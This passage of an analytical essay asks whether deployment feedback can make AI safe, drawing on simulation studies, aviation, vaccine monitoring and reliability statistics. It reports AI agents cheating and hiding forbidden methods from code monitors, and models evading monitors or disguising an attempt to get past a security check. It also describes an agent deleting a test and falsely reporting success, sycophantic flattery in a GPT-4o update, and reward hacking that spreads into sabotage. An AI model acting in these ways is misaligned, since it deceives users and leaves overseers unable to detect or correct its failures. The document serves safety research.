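Replayed conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of traditional tests as evaluations, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

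A separate grader found reasoning about oversight in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.076 per cent of simulated ones, compared with 62 to 76 per cent of answers in the two groups of alignment tests. By this measure, the simulation was very close to real use. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier answers are unlike its own.

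The measurements also depend on seeing the model's reasoning. A grader can easily identify an invented fact if the model writes in its reasoning that it is making one up, but otherwise may have no way to tell. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that future models may leave out such statements or learn to disguise them.

### Checking the method with public conversations

Only OpenAI holds the private conversations behind these forecasts, so outsiders can't easily check or repeat them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers took about 100,000 of these chats, had five newer OpenAI models write the last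 answer in each, and compared the results with the rates in real use.

The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. For ordinary chat, that is surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old, and it is enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one. The estimates are less useful for ranking models. Williams and colleagues found that using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

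For misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as false claims about background work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so they included little that resembled an agent's work.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty about tripled. An outside group could therefore produce rough estimates by itself for many faults, but it would still have to trust OpenAI's figures for the real rates to check whether those estimates were accurate.

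Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies. Eleven of them appeared in a ranking from Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents difficult situations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This may mean that everyday faults are a good guide to dangerous ones. The researchers also considered that Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect everyday faults too. If so, neither ranking would be much help in predicting rare, high-stakes behaviour.

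### Rare failures, new uses and agents

Deployment Simulation cannot measure a behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in ten million. A service that handles fifty million conversations a day would produce about five cases daily. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberately hostile tests for rare and severe failures.

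New uses are harder still, because even a larger sample of old conversations contains only what people asked of the old model. If users learned that it gave up on long tasks, they probably stopped assigning them, so the records will contain few situations in which a more persistent model fails. The simulation also usually generates only one answer at a time, whereas the long-running model's failures developed over many steps.

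To test an agent, researchers also need to simulate its surroundings. An agent may call hundreds of tools, each of which reads or changes files, websites or other programs. Letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

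That is impressive, but the method would probably have struggled to predict either of the failures described above. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as happened with the contest entry. An invented response also cannot reveal an unknown weakness in a real computer system, such as the one the long-running model found.

OpenAI has nevertheless used it on agents. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that in simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended much more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI called the absolute number low. For the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, the company ran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes throughout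 training. The feedback loop should produce this sort of result, in which a developer measures a problem in one model and it is less common in the next.

The halving is probably at least partly real, but the method used to measure it was less reliable for Astra than for Sol. METR, an organisation that independently tests AI models, had warned when it examined Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign, because a model may have learned to avoid detection. METR (2026) added that nobody can rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and in its other alignment tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less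 often than Sol.

### How quickly a known failure can be corrected

Once developers have identified a failure and built tests for it, they still have to find training that removes it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that repaired safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such training for ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, leaking private information, and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small, freely available model.

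The agents started from a survey of published research. For up to 48 hours, each one proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again. They could read each other's results but were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

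Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that training closed. If a model resists a user's false belief 60 per cent of the time and training raises this to 90 per cent, the training has closed three-quarters of the gap. Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, the leading method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, a small increase compared with the difference between a small open model and the strongest commercial ones.

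The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. The agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts and keep the best, so their result partly reflects luck, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The result is better evidence that repeated trial and error works on these problems than that the agents have better ideas.

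A further experiment came closer to a developer's real task. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the score that the researchers reported, which covered only the ten chosen failures, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others. Outsiders can repeat the work on small models because the researchers published their code, but they cannot check the experiment on Opus.

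In the earlier example, developers took three months to turn a failure into a fix, while models improved by 12 points a year. Suppose those 13 weeks consist of four to notice the failure, three to diagnose it and build tests, four to find the right training and two to check the result. If agents reduce the search for training to two days, the process still takes more than nine weeks, and the fix goes into a model that is about 2 points stronger than the one that failed, instead of 3. Most of the delay remains because it comes from the steps that the study took as given.

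Some failures may not allow such a fast search. An agent that needs half an hour for each attempt can make at most 96 in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after two days of continuous work, the agent can make only one attempt in that time. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research on long tasks, perhaps enough that it falls behind progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get. They propose training models to predict which experiments are worth running, and automatically building a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure.

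The researchers also found 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few agents tried to hide a forbidden method from the monitor that reviewed their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a case they had identified as cheating. They caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, in which some had written down their plans.

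Honest agents could still mislead their developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with a systematic error that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leaving the developer confident in a misaligned successor. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that already had good tests. For a failure newly discovered in use, people would first have to decide what counts as fixing it.

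## When failures are frequent and visible enough to learn from

Every correction described so far began when somebody noticed a failure. The second premise is that serious failures show up often enough to keep prompting corrections. Civil aviation is the strongest precedent, because airlines became extremely safe largely by studying crashes and near-crashes for decades.

### How flying became safe

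According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, at roughly 7 per cent a year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts fatal accidents per flight, which fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In 2025 it recorded 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights.

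After a plane crash, somebody outside the airline investigates. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires the country where the accident happened to do this. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It neither runs nor regulates airlines, so it has little reason to protect anyone's reputation. By contrast, OpenAI itself chose, ran and graded the replay of its long-running model's failures.

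Near misses provide far more material to learn from than crashes do. In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential safety reporting system run by an independent unit at NASA. It collects thousands of reports a month and gives pilots immunity for mistakes they report, according to LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018). Without immunity, a pilot who had nearly landed on the wrong runway would have good reason not to report it.

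Regulators can also require a check or repair of every aircraft of a type. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening tore off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The seats next to it were empty, and nobody died. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 170 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the inspections reportedly found other badly bolted panels.

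Even in aviation, many lessons from accidents are lost. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of their reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. The share was lowest in Africa, at 19 per cent, and African airlines also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights compared with 1.32 worldwide. Poor investigation may be part of the reason, but so may the type of aircraft. Turboprops were involved in 71 per cent of African airlines' accidents, and worldwide they had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets that year.

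### What rests on stable designs and known physics

John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, argues that testing alone could never have made airliners this reliable. Their record implies that critical systems run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures. Over that much time, very rare combinations of events matter, and engineers cannot foresee them all. So manufacturers learned gradually, by investigating each failure to find what their tests and models had missed.

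This worked because designs changed little. Manufacturers delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies, at some commercial cost, so that experience with one aircraft would still apply to the next. A lesson about metal fatigue, for example, still holds for a later airliner with a similar body. A language model's successor, however, may be released within months, trained on different data with different methods, and nobody can list the changes in its behaviour the way an engineer can list the changed parts in an aircraft.

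Known physics also lets engineers test with a margin. They can bend a wing further than any storm would, and if it holds, they can trust it under smaller loads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that software rarely allows this because programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, usually not because a measurable stress has grown too large. A program may process a million customer records and then crash on a surname with an apostrophe. Likewise, a language model may refuse a hundred clever requests for dangerous instructions and then comply with a clumsy one.

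Independent investigation and protected reporting depend much less on stable designs, so AI companies could adopt them whether or not governments require it. Fixing a flaw across a whole fleet may even be easier for AI than for aviation, because a developer that hosts its own model can replace every copy within hours, while an airline has to take each aircraft out of service. But identical copies share every flaw, and no developer can recall a model whose weights are public.

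Crashes were common in early aviation, so investigators had plenty of wreckage to study, and no single crash, however terrible, stopped the industry from using what they learned. As crashes became rarer, near misses became more valuable. An AI developer may have to start with near misses if the failure it fears most has never happened.

### A vaccine with a rare side effect

Medicines resemble AI in a different way, because nobody understands the human body well enough to predict every effect of a drug. Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on trials. A trial with a few thousand people will reveal a common side effect but may easily miss one that affects 1 person in 10,000.

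RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, came into use in the United States in 1998. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Chance could easily explain that difference.

By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception. At the normal rate, about 15 infants would have developed it in the week after that many doses anyway, so the reports were not conclusive. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, which suggested that the true number was well above normal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.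 Murphy and colleagues (2001) later estimated that it had caused one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

In less than a year, monitoring found a harm that the trials had been too small to establish. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, partly to look for the same harm.

However, the harm was unusually easy to find. Intussusception is an emergency that doctors can recognise, and it tended to appear within days of a dose. Monitoring is much worse at detecting a small increase in a common illness, or slow damage such as that from leaded petrol. Many failures of language models are similarly hard to detect. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's bad financial advice may lose money two years later and blame the market.

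### What a clean record proves

A short calculation shows how much anyone can conclude when no failures have occurred. Suppose each use of a model independently has the same chance, p, of a particular failure. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

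Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses would be less than 5 per cent. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being lower, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

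Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, a distance over which human drivers would average about three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported crashes are far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so the same test for crashes would take 1.6 million miles without one, or about a month's driving for the same fleet.

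These are the best cases, because they assume that the cars have no failures. To show that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, a developer would need about 11 billion miles of driving. To show that they are 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion.

Suppose a developer's staff give a new agent 10,000 tasks, and it never deletes a file without permission. The upper bound on the rate of unauthorised deletions is then 3 in 10,000 tasks. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the trial cannot rule out 300 such deletions a day.

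A public chat service with 50 million conversations a day produces much stronger evidence, because it handles 1.5 billion conversations in 30 days. If a certain failure has not occurred in any of them, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500 million, which is 150,000 times lower than the bound from the internal trial. This is the best statistical argument for wide deployment, since no developer could run so many realistic tests by itself.

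But at 50 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 500 million still means one failure every ten days, or three a month. Under the rule, a clean period can only rule out an average of more than about three failures in the next period of equal length, however many people use the system. Three offensive replies a month would be an excellent result for a chat service, but if each failure could kill thousands of people, a clean month would provide almost no reassurance.

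Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior belief about a system's reliability. If the system has run for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failure, the observer should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure at t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). After one month without failure, the chance of another is one in two, and the chance of nine more is one in ten. They concluded that anyone who is very confident in a system after a short failure-free record must have been very confident already, and should be able to say why.

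Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) considers a manufacturer that aims to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the manufacturer can justify 90 per cent confidence beforehand that it has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it can justify only 10 per cent confidence, it needs 476 million. Some of that confidence may come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify separately. It is harder to see what would justify 90 per cent confidence in the behaviour of a newly trained language model.

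The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble the uses that matter. If the staff's 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 100 times, and failure depends mostly on the task, they have effectively run 100 tests. The upper bound is then closer to 3 per cent than to 0.03 per cent. In an office where everyone keeps careful backups, the runs may also never include the untidy folders in which the agent would delete the wrong file.

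Cheaper computing allows developers to simulate far more tests than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stressed that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing could show. They wrote that with enough simulated tests, the main doubt shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. OpenAI ran into both problems with Deployment Simulation, where differences between simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors.

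### When the monitor misses failures

The calculation so far assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a monitor catches only a share r of them, each use has a p × r chance of producing a failure that the monitor catches. A developer then needs about 3/(pr) uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a developer with a perfect monitor needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. If the monitor catches one failure in ten, the developer needs 30 million. If it catches one in a thousand, the developer needs 3 billion, which would take the chat service 60 days. For the same reason, when n uses produce no detected failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(rn), where r is the fraction of failures the monitor catches. A monitor that catches a tenth of failures therefore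 gives a bound ten times higher than a perfect monitor would.

Many car crashes go unreported, even though they leave a damaged car and often an insurance claim. Kalra and Paddock compare 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles with an estimated true figure of 382, and 77 reported injuries with an estimated 103. So r, the fraction reported, is about a half for crashes and three-quarters for injuries.

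A developer can sometimes estimate r by using two monitors that work in different ways. Suppose the first finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first monitor caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40 per cent, so its 40 are probably about 40 per cent of all failures, and the total is about 100. Together the monitors found 58 different failures and missed about 42. But the estimated total is too low if both monitors tend to miss the same failures, as they might if both rely on the model's written reasoning and overlook everything it leaves out.

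The share also varies by type of failure. A customer will probably complain if an agent deletes her photographs, but she may never discover that it invented a reference in a long report. If a model has learned to hide a certain kind of failure, r may be close to zero. The required number of uses grows without limit as r approaches zero, so the premise does not hold for such failures even if they happen every day.

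### How much harm occurs before the fix

A developer that waits for failures in use accepts some harm in exchange for the information. On average, that harm is

failure rate × uses per day × days until fixed × harm per failure.

Suppose the chat service gives a certain kind of wrong tax advice once in a million conversations, and each mistake costs somebody 200 dollars. At 50 million conversations a day, it makes this mistake 50 times a day. If the developer needs 30 days to fix the problem, about 1,500 people lose a total of 300,000 dollars. The developer could compensate them all and would still have learned about the fault fairly cheaply.

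The number of days until the fix includes the time to notice the problem. If the monitor catches one failure in ten, the first one it catches will be, on average, the tenth to occur. At 50 failures a day, that takes about five hours, so almost all the harm occurs while the developer is working on the fix.

If the developer had first released the model to 1 per cent of users, mistakes would have occurred once every two days, and the developer would have noticed one after 20 days on average. Another 15 mistakes would have occurred during the 30 days of repair. The total would have been about 25 mistakes costing 5,000 dollars, instead of more than 1,500 costing 300,000. Staged release would have prevented more than 98 per cent of the harm, but finding and fixing the problem would have taken 50 days instead of 30.

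However, it would not have reduced the ten mistakes that occur, on average, before the developer notices one. That number is 1/r and depends only on the monitor. It is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, although with few users the developer may widen the release before the failure has ever occurred. Ten tax mistakes do little harm. But if a failure kills hundreds of people each time, even a perfect monitor would detect it too late to save the first victims, and developers would need another way to find it.

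### Why a new model weakens the old evidence

The calculations above treat the failure rate as constant, but developers keep changing their models, and the feedback loop is meant to make them do so. When engineers do the same with ordinary software, fixing it after each failure, the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found and removed first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find, and removing it helps less.

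In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers raised the average time between failures about 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, but this required the program's total running time to grow almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Ten thousand machines running all the time would hit each of these faults about twice a year, so wide use can reveal faults that testing in a single laboratory would miss.

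A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed system for a long time without trouble. In some large programs with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to do harm as good. Zhao and colleagues argued that if a self-driving test car killed somebody, the manufacturer would have to redesign it, and the redesign could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete.

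A developer need not discard everything learned from the earlier model. Suppose the chat service's model has handled 1.5 billion conversations without a certain failure before being replaced. The developer is 90 per cent confident that the new model behaves the same in this respect, and assumes that otherwise it would fail once in 100,000 conversations. A trial of 10,000 test conversations would hardly help, because a model with that failure rate would pass about 90 per cent of the time. A clean trial would lower the chance that the new model has the fault only from 10 per cent to about 9.

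After 300,000 clean conversations, which the public service would supply in nine minutes, that chance would fall to about half a per cent. But if the model were bad, about three users would have met the failure during those conversations. The old record is therefore valuable, but its value depends on how good the developer's reasons are for thinking that the models are alike. Littlewood and Strigini noted that no convincing measure of similarity exists even for ordinary software.

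A long series of successful models does not remove the problem either. If we know only that a method has succeeded eight times out of eight, a standard formula gives the chance of a ninth success as (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini thought even such estimates were probably optimistic, because they assume the next product is like the earlier ones.

### Frequent small failures and rare large ones

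Small failures are easier to count than large ones, but they can be a poor guide to them. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, reported in July 2026 that accidents had fallen from 95 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, and fatal accidents from 10 to 4. Yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people. IATA defines accidents differently, so its totals do not match ICAO's, but its figures also show that a few accidents caused most of the deaths. Two crashes accounted for more than 77 per cent of the deaths on board that it counted in 2025, while the most common accidents included tail strikes and damage on the ground.

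Suppose the chat service has a second fault, besides the tax advice, that occurs once in 10 billion conversations and does 10 billion dollars of damage each time. Over 30 days the expected number of these failures is 0.15, so the expected harm is 1.5 billion dollars, or 5,000 times the harm from the tax mistakes. Yet there is an 86 per cent chance that none will occur that month. Halving the tax mistakes would clearly improve the developer's statistics but remove about one ten-thousandth of the expected harm.

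Counting small failures can be misleading. Companies that test self-driving cars record how often the human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues consider it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat a fall in this number as proof of greater safety, partly because doing so gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the car. A driver who rarely needs to intervene may also trust the car too much and react too late when intervention is needed. Similarly, people who have approved an agent's last thousand commands without finding a mistake may read the next one carelessly.

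Some small failures are nevertheless very informative, which is why aviation's near-miss reports are useful. A near miss has the same cause as a disaster, but luck or a last safeguard prevents the harm. The lost door panel would probably have killed someone if the seats beside it had been occupied. OpenAI's long-running model did little damage when it disguised an attempt to get past a security check, but the incident was very informative about how a model might escape control. Even a thousand errors in hotel dates would reveal almost nothing about that risk.

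Sheahan and Carroll found a close match between everyday faults and the Petri ranking, which is weak evidence of a broader link. But Petri tests models in artificial situations, and there are no catastrophes to compare its results with.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, which makes separate protection systems necessary. Using separate systems can greatly reduce the evidence required. Showing that one system fails no more than once in 100 million demands takes 300 million trials without a failure. If two systems each fail no more than once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, together they are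 just as reliable, and each needs only 30,000 trials.

This benefit depends on failures being independent, and they rarely are fully independent. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because inputs that were difficult for one version tended to be difficult for the others. Two monitors based on similar language models probably share blind spots too, and a developer would need to observe many joint failures to measure how often they fail together.

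## Fixes that remove the sign of a problem but not its cause

A monitor's blind spots also matter when a developer tries to fix the failures it has found. The argument's third premise is that fixes remove the causes of failures. A fix corrects a cause if it makes the failure rarer wherever that cause operates, including where nobody checks. If the failure becomes rarer only where somebody checks, or just harder to notice, the fix has suppressed a symptom.

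A fix that removes the cause of a problem and one that removes only its sign can look identical to the developer. Suppose a coding agent falsely claims to have finished a task 1,000 times a month, and a monitor catches 40 per cent of these claims, so the developer sees 400. After retraining, the developer sees 200. The agent may now be making only 500 false claims, with the monitor still catching 40 per cent, or it may still be making 1,000 but wording them so convincingly that the monitor catches only 20 per cent.

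Removing the sign of a problem is sometimes enough. If a chatbot swears at customers, the swearing itself is the harm, so a filter that deletes it solves most of the problem. But if a fix only makes a model more convincing when it falsely claims that its software works, customers still have broken software and are less likely to find out.

### Rewarding fewer error messages

Wentworth's main illustration in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is a software executive who worries about errors in the company's product. The executive pays programmers a bonus for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard and fines them for changes that add more. The programmers soon learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody sees the new problems.

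Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model towards answers that people rate highly, works the same way. He accepts that it will probably fix some problems in the short term. But people systematically overlook some mistakes, and the training favours those mistakes. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" among approaches to alignment because it is the only one he knows of that makes problems less visible. On his account, selection is enough to hide problems even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful, just as large organisations hide problems without any employee deciding to.

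He also considers the obvious reply that companies create such incentives all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that companies do hide problems, that the public often learns of them only after a disaster, and that twentieth-century organisations lacked the means to kill everyone.

Coding agents already produce silent failures much like those in the story. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. When it could not convert one, it deleted that test and reported with a tick that it had converted the tests. Around 2 per cent of sessions contained severe cases of overstating success, and about as many contained severe cases of evading monitoring.

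An agent can also turn off a warning without apparently trying to hide anything. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on the chat service Slack. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. Neither case shows whether training on approval was to blame, but in both the agent removed a signal that people needed to notice a problem.

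### When approval can correct a cause

The travel agency's booking error is a small counterexample to Wentworth's claim, because the same training method both caused and corrected it. Raters who preferred brisk replies had taught the model to guess at ambiguous dates, and the engineers then used better comparisons to teach it to ask. This worked because they knew what to look for and could tell a good answer from a bad one.

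Suppose a model answers difficult tax questions and is right 20 per cent of the time. In training, it earns 1 point for an answer the rater accepts, nothing for one in which the rater finds an error, and half a point for answering "I don't know". If raters catch a quarter of the wrong answers, a guess earns 1 − 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.8 points on average, so training will favour guessing. "I don't know" scores higher than guessing only when raters catch more than 62.5 per cent of the wrong answers.

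The developer could instead deduct 3 points for every error that a rater finds. A guess then earns only 0.2 points on average, so honesty scores higher even though the raters are no better at finding errors. But the penalty also increases the reward for concealment. If the model learns to write wrong answers that raters catch only a tenth of the time, a guess earns 0.68 points on average and again scores higher than honesty. That improvement in concealment adds 0.48 points to the average score for a guess, compared with 0.12 under the original scoring.

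Training on approval is most likely to fix the cause of a problem when raters can check the result, for example by running the code or looking up the reference, and when doing the job is easier for the model than faking it. Wentworth's executive could have tied pay to fewer customer complaints, or hired people to use the product and look for faults. Wentworth's criticism applies best to work that raters cannot check, which will become more common as models take on tasks that few people understand.

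### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of approval misleading a developer. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

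To train such updates, OpenAI has the model write several responses to a prompt, rates each response using a combination of reward signals, and makes the higher-rated responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

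The company's tests before release mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a model trained to win users' approval should do well when users rate it.

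Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable figures, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted only about five days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many of them may have received bad advice in that time.

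OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came only from testers' judgement and user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to the approval process, planned early trials with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also acknowledged that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

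The episode counts partly against Wentworth. Approval training made the model worse, but the problem was so crude that users noticed it within days. A milder version might have stayed in place for months while ratings continued to show satisfied users. Restoring the old model undid the mistake but did not correct its cause. To do that, OpenAI would have to train later models on user ratings without making them sycophantic, and neither of its two accounts includes measurements of sycophancy before and after.

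### Misbehaviour that survives safety training

Reward hacking means scoring well in training or on a test without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding model might make its program exit before the tests run so that an automatic grader records a pass. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

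The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios, and tried to sabotage research code while working as a coding agent.

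Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through many steps. A developer that tested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the training had fixed the misalignment.

Three remedies worked better: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment did not follow. A plausible explanation is that the model otherwise came to see itself as a rule-breaker, and permission prevented that inference. If so, the wider misbehaviour came from the model's view of itself, which training on polite conversation did little to change.

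Earlier work had suggested that narrow training can have broad effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, after which it also advised a bored user to try expired medicines. Some safety researchers took this as good news, reasoning that a few good examples might likewise make a model behave well in general, so a developer would not have to correct every failure separately.

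The same essay reports that in August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated freely on graded tasks. Yet it did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

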